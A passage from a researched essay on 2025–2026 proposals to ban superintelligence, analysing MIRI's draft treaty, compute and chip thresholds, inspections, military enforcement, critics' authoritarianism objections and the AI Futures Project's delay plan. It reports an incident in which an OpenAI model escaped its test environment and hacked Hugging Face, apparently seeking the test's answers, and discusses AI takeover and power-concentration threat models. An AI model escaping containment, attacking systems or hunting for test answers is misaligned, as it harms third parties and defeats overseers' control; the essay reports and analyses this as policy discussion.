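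Shapira concluded that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of their estimates of the probability of doom, and that they would propose very similar rules if they agreed on 25 or 40 percent. This is largely right about the ban. Ball writes in *2023* that he would support one if he believed an AI could master molecular engineering overnight, as Yudkowsky has suggested it might. Shapira's conclusion is less convincing about licensing, because Ball thinks requiring advance approval could make AI less safe by locking in the assumptions of the regulators' own time. He said the FDA still tests drugs for their average effect on large populations, although many diseases need treatments tailored to one patient. If an AI regulator made a similar mistake, licensing might raise the chance of catastrophe, and the mistake would be worse the more dangerous AI was.

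## November 2025: MIRI's draft treaty and the powers it would create

Ball had complained that nobody would feel good about signing a version of the Statement detailed enough to put into practice. MIRI published such a text in the month of the debate. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and an appendix on how governments would find the world's AI chips. They offer it as an illustration and describe most of its numbers as guesses, but it is specific enough for readers to test the authoritarianism charge clause by clause, which they couldn't do with the Statement. A shorter version, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), followed in May.

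Article II defines superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The Statement's definition is about outperforming people, so a system could meet one definition and not the other. A second clause, which matters more in practice, requires members to assume that anyone who trains an AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

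The treaty would bind governments, which would have to pass laws binding everyone else:

- States must stop prohibited work on their territory, declare their chips, admit inspectors and refuse to sell AI chips to non-members.
- Companies need approval for larger training runs. They must keep larger groups of chips in monitored buildings, and can't move or scrap those chips without permission.
- Individuals may not carry out, teach or publish prohibited research, and some would have to answer inspectors' questions about their work.

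### A council of two

Under Article III, an Executive Council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. The Council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, approve training runs and classify research. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The Council could invite other members into its discussions, but they would have no vote.

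This gives each of the two great powers a real check on the other. Neither could turn the agency against the other, and two rivals are unlikely to conspire to create a world police force. Thiel's imagined world state, by contrast, has no rival to restrain it. The agency's director serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall them sooner.

Other members have far less protection. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council adopts it, and other members can only recommend changes. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it. Even the Netherlands, the home of ASML, could acquire duties that its parliament had never approved. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board has 35 members. They leave the Council's membership open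 to negotiation and expect that other powerful states may join, but they want to keep it small so that it can act quickly.

The director's emergency powers serve the same purpose. If waiting would be dangerous, the director can immediately lower the compute limits or widen the research restrictions. The change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it. Thirty days is short by the standards of national emergencies, but an experiment that was legal one week could still become illegal the next under a rule no legislature had seen.

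The vetoes make the rules hard to loosen as well as to tighten. If American voters elected a government that wanted looser rules, it would have to get China's agreement or withdraw from the treaty. The critics are therefore partly right about who decides. The draft puts important decisions beyond the reach of any single electorate and gives half the control to China's government, which holds no competitive elections, but it does not create a world government.

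### Sixteen chips

Article IV limits training by the number of calculations it takes. Anyone may use up to 10²² without telling the agency. Developers need approval to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anything larger is banned. People may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ calculations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³, so it would have needed approval. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ and would have been banned.

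A developer seeking approval must give the agency all its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site, and both sides must approve the training run in writing. A Brazilian company training a model smaller than GPT-3 would therefore need a Chinese official's signature. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency can halt the run partway through. The agency can make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the upper limit. Ball might see that power as the beginning of his sanctioned laboratory.

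Under Article V, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must, within 120 days, be in a building that the agency knows about and can inspect. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, but smaller groups of chips might have to be moved into them. The owners of those chips would then use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

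Simple arithmetic shows whom these limits would catch. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common level of precision for training. Real training runs waste much of that, so suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen chips would then do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second. Dividing 10²⁴ by that figure gives about 156 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues assume a more efficient owner, who uses 8-bit numbers to double the speed and gets half of each chip's theoretical maximum. On that assumption the job takes two years, and other owners would fare as follows:

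| Owner | Size in H100s | Time to 10²² (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ (illegal) | Must the chips be in a monitored building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a gaming PC | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 to 3 years | 100 to 300 years | No |
| Small firm with one server | 8 | 15 days | 4 years | No |
| Well-funded university lab | 16 | 7 days | 2 years | No |
| Lab with three servers | 24 | 5 days | 16 months | Yes |
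| Company with a small cluster | 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Yes |
| Giant data centre | 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Yes |

The sizes for the gaming PC and the university lab come from MIRI, which estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

The limits on chips and on training are separate, so a laboratory with 16 chips would not have to register them but would need American and Chinese inspectors on the premises for any single training job lasting more than about a week. The small firm would need them for jobs lasting more than about two weeks. Most academic projects are much smaller. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters to 100 million tokens (word fragments) of new text takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, less than half a percent of the lower limit. The rule would most affect groups that train new models from scratch.

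Hobbyists with a machine or two fall below the chip limit. But the draft's definition can include any hardware that people could repurpose for AI, and the draft treats chips in one place as a single group. By MIRI's ratio, about 50 to 160 gaming PCs equal 16 H100s, so a big internet café or an animation studio might have to register. An annex could easily exempt such businesses, and probably would, since MIRI chose the limit partly to spare consumers.

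The fewer undeclared chips there are in one place, the more intrusive the search for them would be. Satellites can spot 10,000 chips, but are little help in finding 1,000 and no help in finding 100. For groups of 16 to 100, the appendix relies mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, monitoring of the black market, and sting operations with officials posing as buyers or sellers. It allows two years to find them all, although Article V allows only 120 days. The search for these small groups would resemble a drugs investigation, though few people own enough hardware to be affected.

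The restrictions would affect more people if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms needed a third as much computing power each year to get the same result, the agency would have to cut the chip limit by the same factor to keep pace. The limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. After four years, a good gaming PC would exceed it.

The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it would have to work extremely well. If methods still improved by a factor of 1.3 each year, the limit would fall to a single H100 in under eleven years. Even at a factor of 1.1, it would take 29 years, and Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. They mention lowering the limit to eight chips as a possible revision, and the director could impose that change overnight for a month.

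The draft treaty leaves private conversations with chatbots largely unmonitored. Article VII puts inspectors, cameras and other sensors in declared data centres to check whether the chips are training new models or only running old ones. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models couldn't do much to help anyone build a superintelligence, so they saw little need to control what people did with them. Models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures. In practice that could mean reading what people type, which would come much closer to the surveillance state that critics fear.

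The treaty would leave governments with more privacy than companies. Article VII allows fewer visits by foreign inspectors to sensitive sites such as military data centres, where the agency might rely more on automated checks. MIRI admits that other members may think this unfair. Armies would probably not accept any inspection otherwise.

### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII restricts research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers the design of better AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run across many sites to avoid detection. The agency would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

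The line between lawful and forbidden research is harder to draw than this suggests. Google researchers working on machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven. Under Article VIII of their draft, a lawful translation project might therefore have led to a forbidden discovery. Article IX would have each government set up a secure channel for reporting such accidents. The inventors would presumably have reported the transformer through that channel and not published it.

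Each government would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research and punish those who do restricted work. American and Chinese officials could interview people in any member country who used to do restricted work or now do something similar. They could also track where those people work and place auditors inside some organisations. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct.

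The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials interpret "adjacent areas". MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ roughly a million. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and it hopes to keep the restrictions narrow. But the agency could widen the definition later, and the article doesn't cap the number of people covered.

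Under Article IX, penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter, but national law would set the details. An American researcher would get a jury trial, while a Chinese researcher would be tried in courts that answer to the Communist Party, under a law the treaty required China to pass. The draft sets no maximum sentence. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that members might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, the same legal category as extermination and enslavement. That charge would require proof of intent, but under Article II members are to presume such intent whenever someone breaks the training limits without permission. If a national law copied that presumption, defendants would have to prove their innocence.

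Three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) said in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that banning AI research was "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some kinds of research. He also called the difficulty of verifying such a ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

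Another precedent is American export control on encryption, which treated strong encryption software as a weapon until 1996. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had written a free encryption program, spent three years under criminal investigation after it spread abroad. Prosecutors never charged him, and the program spread anyway. These cases show that democracies can restrict research without becoming dictatorships, but also that officials have pursued writers and programmers for sharing ideas. Here the text confirms the charge of harsh policing more than it rebuts it, even if few people are at risk.

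Article X would, on paper, protect anyone who reports a hidden data centre or a forbidden project in good faith, along with their family, from dismissal, prosecution and violence. Contracts that forbid such reports would have no force, and other members would offer asylum. The nuclear treaties contain nothing like this. The article would help people who defied a government that was cheating, which an authoritarian treaty would be unlikely to do. However, the appendix also calls for leaders to promote informing on hidden chips as a patriotic duty, which could be abused in a country that already encourages citizens to inform on each other.

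### Inspections and air strikes

Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. Until then, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Article X caps these inspections at twenty a year in each country. They also need the Council's unanimous approval, so the two founders, the United States and China, could each block an inspection of their own territory. The two countries would instead rely on their own intelligence agencies to catch each other cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

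If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make a country give up its AI hardware. Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build a superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attack. The member does not need a Council vote before taking them, although it needs the Council's permission to inspect a suspicious building.

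Except in emergencies, the article allows force only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The attacker must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The Council reviews every attack afterwards.

The Council acts only by consensus, which weakens that review. If the United States bombed a data centre in a smaller country, the Council presumably could not condemn the attack unless the United States agreed. Members would also have promised not to retaliate against an attack that met the article's conditions.

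DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released to the public in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, three times the agreement's limit. If a country outside the agreement trained a model of that size, members would assume that it was trying to build a superintelligence, and any of them could threaten its data centre. People everywhere could still use DeepSeek-V3 itself, because the agreement leaves existing models alone. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. Such a margin is sensible in domestic regulation, where a breach might lead to a fine, but it is much harder to justify where a breach could lead to war. The only safeguard against that is the requirement of proportionality.

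The legal basis is also doubtful. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter mentions that right only "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how far a state may act before one. A treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that never joined it. One precedent in the commentary is the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Five years later the same two countries invaded Iraq, believing, or claiming to believe, that they had credible evidence of weapons that turned out not to exist.

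Similar treaties usually leave threats of attack unstated. The authors agree with Soares that a clear threat deters better, and they add that clear conditions make abuse harder. That is reasonable, but Article XII would also make attacks on other countries more respectable and let each member judge for itself when one was necessary. This danger differs from the one in most versions of the authoritarianism charge, because no world authority would order the attacks. Such an authority might well show more restraint than a frightened country acting on its own.

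The treaty would put economic pressure on non-members. Under Article VI, members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making machines. The agency would also control sales to non-members of other modern chips, including the processors in phones and cars. If it used that power fully, a country that stayed out could struggle to run a modern economy, even though membership would be nominally voluntary.

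### Getting out

Article XV gives the agreement no end date. A member may leave with a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula from older arms treaties. During that year it must give up or permanently disable all its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it remains open to attack under Article XII if it seems to be working on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They want to prevent another case like North Korea's, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb.

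A small country that left the treaty would have to give up most of its AI industry. The United States and China would have the same obligation, but it would be hard to enforce against them. The harshest exit terms would therefore mostly affect countries that had no vote on the rules.

The authors intend the prohibition to be conditional. In the body of their paper, they suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also want safeguards against mass unemployment and concentrated power before lifting them. Another possible condition is "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution", which sounds much like what Ball warned about.

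The draft's fifteen articles contain none of these conditions. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years, which all members can attend, but only the Council can change anything. As written, the ban would last until the United States and China agreed to end it or one of them withdrew. The draft could have set an expiry date for the research restrictions, with renewal by a vote of all members. That would have answered part of the charge, though each renewal would also have given some government a chance to let the ban lapse.

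### The authors' defence

Scher and colleagues ask whether their own plan would enable authoritarianism, and concede that governments could abuse the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. A 2026 conference version of the paper lists "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the plan's drawbacks. But they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with few means for anyone else to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt, they say, would give the world time to build institutions that could prevent this.

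This argument works best against people who doubt the authors' main prediction, that a superintelligence would escape everyone's control. If it did escape, nobody could use it to become a dictator. Critics who think AI will be controllable should therefore take the prospect of private tyranny seriously. Ball doubts that intelligence brings so much power, but the rentier state he fears is close to what the authors fear.

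Their other defence is that governments already do most of these things. They point out that the United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A civil libertarian might answer that existing surveillance is a reason to worry about more of it. The comparison is stronger for monitoring chips than for monitoring people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site, so permanent inspectors in a few hundred data centres would hardly be a step towards tyranny, but it would be much more unusual for Chinese officials to question American computer scientists about their research.

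MIRI suggests three kinds of safeguard, which the treaty's articles provide only in part: control by several countries, narrowly defined powers, and transparency. At first, only two countries would have control. The powers over training and chips are narrowly defined by numbers, but the power over research depends on a definition that the agency can revise. Article XII requires attackers to explain their actions publicly, but test results on new models stay secret unless the director decides that releasing them may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

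The draft treaty's biggest omission is an independent judge. Researchers and companies can ask the agency to clarify or move the boundary of forbidden research, but only governments can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. A company that lost its training permit because a Chinese inspector wanted to protect a Chinese competitor would depend on its own government to take up the case. National courts could review the conduct of national agencies, but they couldn't overrule the inspector. A small international tribunal would weaken the agreement very little and would address the complaint about unaccountable power better than anything in the current draft.

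### Criticism and later versions

There is little published criticism of the draft on grounds of liberty. The harshest attack on the team's work, the blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), predates the draft and concerns an earlier technical paper by three team members. The post called the paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" in which the "cure may be worse than the disease". It objected to compulsory surveillance and off switches built into chips, and warned that such centralised control would invite corruption and abuse.

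Some of this applies to the November draft, since Article VII allows devices that would let the Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how people were using them. The commentary also mentions, but does not adopt, the idea of the United States and China installing off switches in each other's data centres. A switch that needs two rival governments to agree is much less frightening than one that a single government controls. But it would still be a tempting target for hackers, and data centres run software for hospitals and banks as well as chatbots.

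The thresholds can also be criticized as stricter than they need to be. The European Union's AI Act applies its toughest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. The draft bans training at a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the Californian one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends this caution on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take. The laws also serve a different purpose, imposing paperwork and safety duties on models that companies may still build. Even so, 16 chips would need about a thousand years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. If the limits only had to stop people from repeating those runs, they could be much looser.

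The version that Scher presented in August 2025 set the limit at eight H100 chips, as the book did, and the team raised it to 16 before publishing the draft in November. The core of the plan has not changed since then. The conference paper and the May summary both keep the 16-chip limit, the ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations and a Council that starts with two members, and the summary still provides for military action as a last resort. When Scher and colleagues published the draft, they promised a follow-up on the threat of authoritarianism, but they do not seem to have published it.

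Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has since described the plan in more military terms, calling it a "defensive military coalition" and comparing it with former enemies who united against an urgent common threat. This description fits the text better than the comparison with nuclear inspectors, because the plan depends heavily on Washington, Beijing and the threat of force. It may also reassure people who fear a world state, since allies remain separate countries. But past alliances have differed in what happened to them once the threat was gone. The one between the Soviet Union and the West fell apart within a few years of defeating Hitler, while NATO has continued for 35 years after the Soviet Union's collapse.

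## Spring to autumn 2026: the treaty campaign widens and its critics answer

MIRI's draft left military force to individual countries. In the spring of 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, some people argued that anyone who really believed AI would cause extinction must approve of such attacks. Yudkowsky responded on April 13 with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong explaining how military force used by countries would differ from a private attack.

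### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky's case against private violence is mostly practical. If someone bombs one data centre or kills one executive, every other company carries on, and the public turns against the attacker's cause. Only a rule that binds everyone could work, and only states can enforce one. He therefore wants "state-backed universal conditional applications of force meant to be predictable and avoided". People who know exactly what the law punishes can choose not to do it, so states seldom have to use force to uphold a good law. He hopes that Altman will have nothing to fear except the ordinary law, plus one rule against building superintelligence.

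He applies the same distinction to the air strikes in his 2023 TIME essay. He says he meant that states should use conventional missiles to defend a ban that was already working, and he accuses some opponents of inventing quotations about bombing or "nuking" data centres.

Yudkowsky also answers the authoritarianism charge. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. He writes that they were wrong, because the weapons spread far more slowly than pessimists had forecast and ordinary people never had to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thinks that for nearly everyone, a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips into an illegal data centre would be "a very small addition to the list of things they must not do".

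That example makes the rule sound narrower than it would be. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 16 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars, and a researcher could break its ban on publication without owning any chips.

Predictable laws protect people, but most of the critics are asking for a different protection. Neither Chilson nor Ball was worried that the police would act at random. Apartheid South Africa published its pass laws, and everyone knew what would happen to a black worker caught without the right papers. The laws were still tyrannical because the people who had to obey them had no vote. Yudkowsky explains well why a law is better than a firebomb, but he doesn't say who should write the law or how the people under it could change it.

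MIRI's draft also has a weakness by his standard, because it lets the agency's director widen the research ban immediately in an emergency. Researchers can't reliably avoid committing an offence if its definition may change next week. A country outside the treaty would get a warning before an air strike, so the strike would be predictable and avoidable in Yudkowsky's sense, but the country would have had no part in making the rule.

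One reader of the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states can always be relied on to provide it. The reader argued that Parliament fought Charles I because he was violating the norms of his own realm, and that many modern states exempt themselves from their own rules. The reader concluded that private resistance to people who seem to be trying to kill everyone may sometimes be right. That conclusion is hard to accept in a country with working courts and elections. But the reader is right that states can't always be relied on, and this matters for a treaty that would depend on China's police as much as America's.

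The essay also defends the free speech of AI company critics whom opponents accuse of inciting violence. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw the publication of some research. A government can ban technical instructions without banning opinions, as it tries to do with nuclear weapons. It would have more trouble with a paper arguing that a new training method is safe, because the paper would have to describe the method.

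### Miotti's treaty and the objection that there is nothing to ban

On June 24 Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in Persuasion, an online magazine about politics and ideas. Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building an AI that could wipe out humanity.

Miotti thinks governments could enforce the treaty because advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, comes out of a large industrial process that leaves traces. They would use satellites and other intelligence to look for big new data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly counted each other's missile launchers from orbit after 1972, and promised not to interfere with the satellites. Few ways to enforce a ban seem less intrusive, since nobody has to search a home or question a scientist. But this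 method only works on big sites. One of Persuasion's readers called Miotti's confidence "completely naive and dangerous", because scientists could develop the decisive algorithm on much less hardware without anyone outside the building knowing.

Miotti's next article was more urgent. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published by TIME on September 23, Miotti (2026) told governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". An obvious one had come that summer, when an OpenAI model broke out of its supposedly secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently looking for the test's answers. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so a government that wanted to act at once would have to start with a domestic law. Voters could reverse such a law more easily than a treaty, but it would not stop anyone in other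 countries from building superintelligence.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, had replied to the first article in July with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. Kaplan thinks the fear rests on three mistakes. He argues that intelligence is a loose collection of skills that nobody can measure on one scale, that self-improvement always runs into a limit, and that computers have only the goals people give them. To illustrate the limit, he notes that a web browser can be made faster but can never fetch a page before the user asks for it.

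The second argument shows that a limit exists, but not that it is near human ability. Kaplan supports the third with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks, and after escaping, the model only finished its task and reported the results. This is some evidence against a machine with ambitions of its own, but much weaker evidence that people are in control, since nobody at OpenAI had asked the model to attack another company.

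The article's subtitle is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," but governments do this quite often. Dozens of countries outlaw human cloning, which nobody is known to have done, and enforce the ban through ordinary medical law. Kaplan's better objection is that superintelligence, unlike cloning, is hard to define. He argues that no test separates research leading to superintelligence from other advanced AI research, so an effective ban would have to stop all advanced AI research and take today's best systems off the market.

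This is as close as Kaplan comes to the authoritarianism charge. He objects that the ban is badly defined and unnecessary, but doesn't mention tyranny. He wants experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, which is closer to Tegmark's idea of an FDA for AI than to Ball's position.

Kaplan also doubts that satellites would help, because a large data centre might be streaming films or processing Amazon orders. He compares assuming otherwise to assuming that every speedboat off South America is running drugs. Miotti could answer that satellites only have to tell inspectors where to look, but then someone has to go inside, which makes the method much more intrusive. The alternative is to act on suspicion. That makes Kaplan's comparison a grim one, because American forces had been blowing up suspected drug boats in the Caribbean since September 2025 without first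 searching them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, compared a ban on superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920, 17 years before anyone ran one. His point is that people can't sensibly regulate a machine before they know how it will work. He doesn't make the authoritarianism charge either.

The two objections are in tension. A ban on jet engines in 1920 would have been pointless, but it would hardly have oppressed anyone, because nobody could have broken it. If superintelligence is equally remote, a ban on it alone would need no policing. The coercion comes from the wider limits on chips and research, which advocates want because they think superintelligence may be close.

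Another of Persuasion's readers made the authoritarianism charge against Miotti. The reader wrote that a ban seems to need an institution that decides what counts as superintelligence, who is breaking the rules and how to enforce them, so that attempts to eliminate ultimate power "often seem to recreate an ultimate authority somewhere else". But the three jobs need not go to one institution, and Miotti did not propose that they should. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments agreed on the list of controlled chemicals, an agency inspects the factories, and member states and the UN Security Council handle punishment.

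### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed something between a ban and a licence on July 9. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new one, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and AIs "smarter than humans in every way" arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the scenario, which they call Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes four principles:

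1. Governments forbid companies to let AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress runs away.
2. Companies publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look* report, that he wanted to see "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model.
3. Companies in other countries catch up, because nobody can race ahead in secret.
4. Each side gains the power to destroy the chips that the other has added since the deal, either through remote kill switches or because the new data centres stand in third countries. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

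The fourth principle, "mutually assured compute destruction", is a safeguard in case the deal collapses. By then both countries would own perhaps ten or a hundred times as many chips, so a new race would be far faster than the old one. Destroying the new chips would put both countries back roughly where they started.

Much of the plan is about concentrated power. The AI Futures Project expects that if the race continues and someone manages to control a superintelligence, "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" could in effect take over the world. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI is more dangerous to democracy than nuclear weapons because a president could use a superintelligence, but not warheads, to win a domestic political struggle.

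Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and other countries could check compliance, with no single global regulator. This was the most concrete answer yet to Ball's fear of a sanctioned research monopoly, because dozens of companies would do the research in public.

It is also nearly the opposite of MIRI's draft, which would make publishing such research a crime. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked for bans on sharing research, Kokotajlo answered that bans would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad "for the usual reasons". He didn't rule out bans if there were enough political support and a way to limit the damage.

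Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the delay should last about a decade rather than fifty years. The team estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that anyone cheating with the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Over a longer period, better algorithms would let people train dangerous AIs on ordinary university hardware. To stop that entirely, Alexander writes, governments might need "authoritarian-seeming interventions". This concession from a supporter of restraint suggests that the charge of authoritarianism gets stronger the longer a delay lasts, and Yudkowsky and Soares speak of eighty years.

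If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train in 2029 would take less than one chip eleven years later, in 2040. If they improve only 1.3-fold each year, it would still take about 5,600 chips, far too many for a garage. The plan tries to slow this improvement, but it also makes companies publish what they find, so it depends on there being few dramatic discoveries.

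*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the plan does not specify how the governments would settle a dispute. In one episode, set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese technique. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi gives way. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and contrasts it with the World Trade Organization, which has a formal procedure for disputes. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the United States has paralysed that organisation's appeals court since 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges. Still, smaller countries get no more say under the plan than under MIRI's draft, and Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

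The same critic thinks the plan would make mass surveillance easy. The plan would have inspectors tap the cables inside data centres, and would ban new advanced models that people could run on their own machines. Kokotajlo says customers' conversations would stay private. According to the critic, however, the firm promise not to store them covers at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, a weaker promise covers another 100 million, and no promise covers a further 100 billion. If all three categories were full, only about 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing would have any promise of privacy.

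Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on downloadable models. If so, he and his colleagues should change the plan, because the limit on private computing and the ban are the two features most likely to alarm a civil libertarian. He also argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives. Another reader pointed out that the American government can already, in theory, access conversations on any large company's servers. But it generally has to go through the company, and a tap on the hardware would let it bypass that step.

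A reader in the same discussion also objected that for every plan to spread power widely, there is a similar plan in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that one. Kokotajlo answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much less dangerous than one dictator. He is right about that, but the objection is a good reason to put safeguards in the treaty itself, where they are harder to drop.

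The scenario might also trouble Ball because most Americans in it live on payments from the state, which looks a lot like the rentier state he fears. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and in the scenario's mid-2030s the economy roughly doubles every year. Only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend". Kokotajlo also worries that governments have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". However, he expects the job losses with or without a deal, and the dividend is meant to soften them.

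Under Plan A, governments would hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes the nuclear weapons, around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are safe. Presidents would still set policy, but an AI could refuse to help with a coup. This might protect people from tyrants better than any treaty, but it would also be the hardest step to undo. The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it did, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

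### September at the United Nations

World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September, but did not come close to a ban. By Aguirre's account, the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned on the Monday that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Emmanuel Macron and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wanted stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident reporting.

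The 22 countries are about one in nine UN members. A declaration that AI must stay under human control sets no limit on chips or training and gives nobody the power to inspect or punish. The companies' requests would make failures easier to notice but would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Thiel had argued that frightened people would hand power to whoever promised them safety. That summer an AI escaped from a test and attacked a company, but the governments' response was much milder than he had feared.

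The Security Council has the power to go further. In 2004 it ordered every country to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists, without asking each parliament to ratify a treaty. A similar resolution on superintelligence would bind countries that had never agreed to it and give a ban much firmer legal footing than MIRI's appeal to self-defence. It would also let five permanent members, whom the rest of the world can't vote out, make law for everyone. The United States, one of the five, can veto any resolution. As long as Trump refused international rules, a ban could come only from national legislatures, such as those in Washington and London, where members were proposing bills.

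## September to December 2026: bills to ban superintelligence and the objections to their penalties

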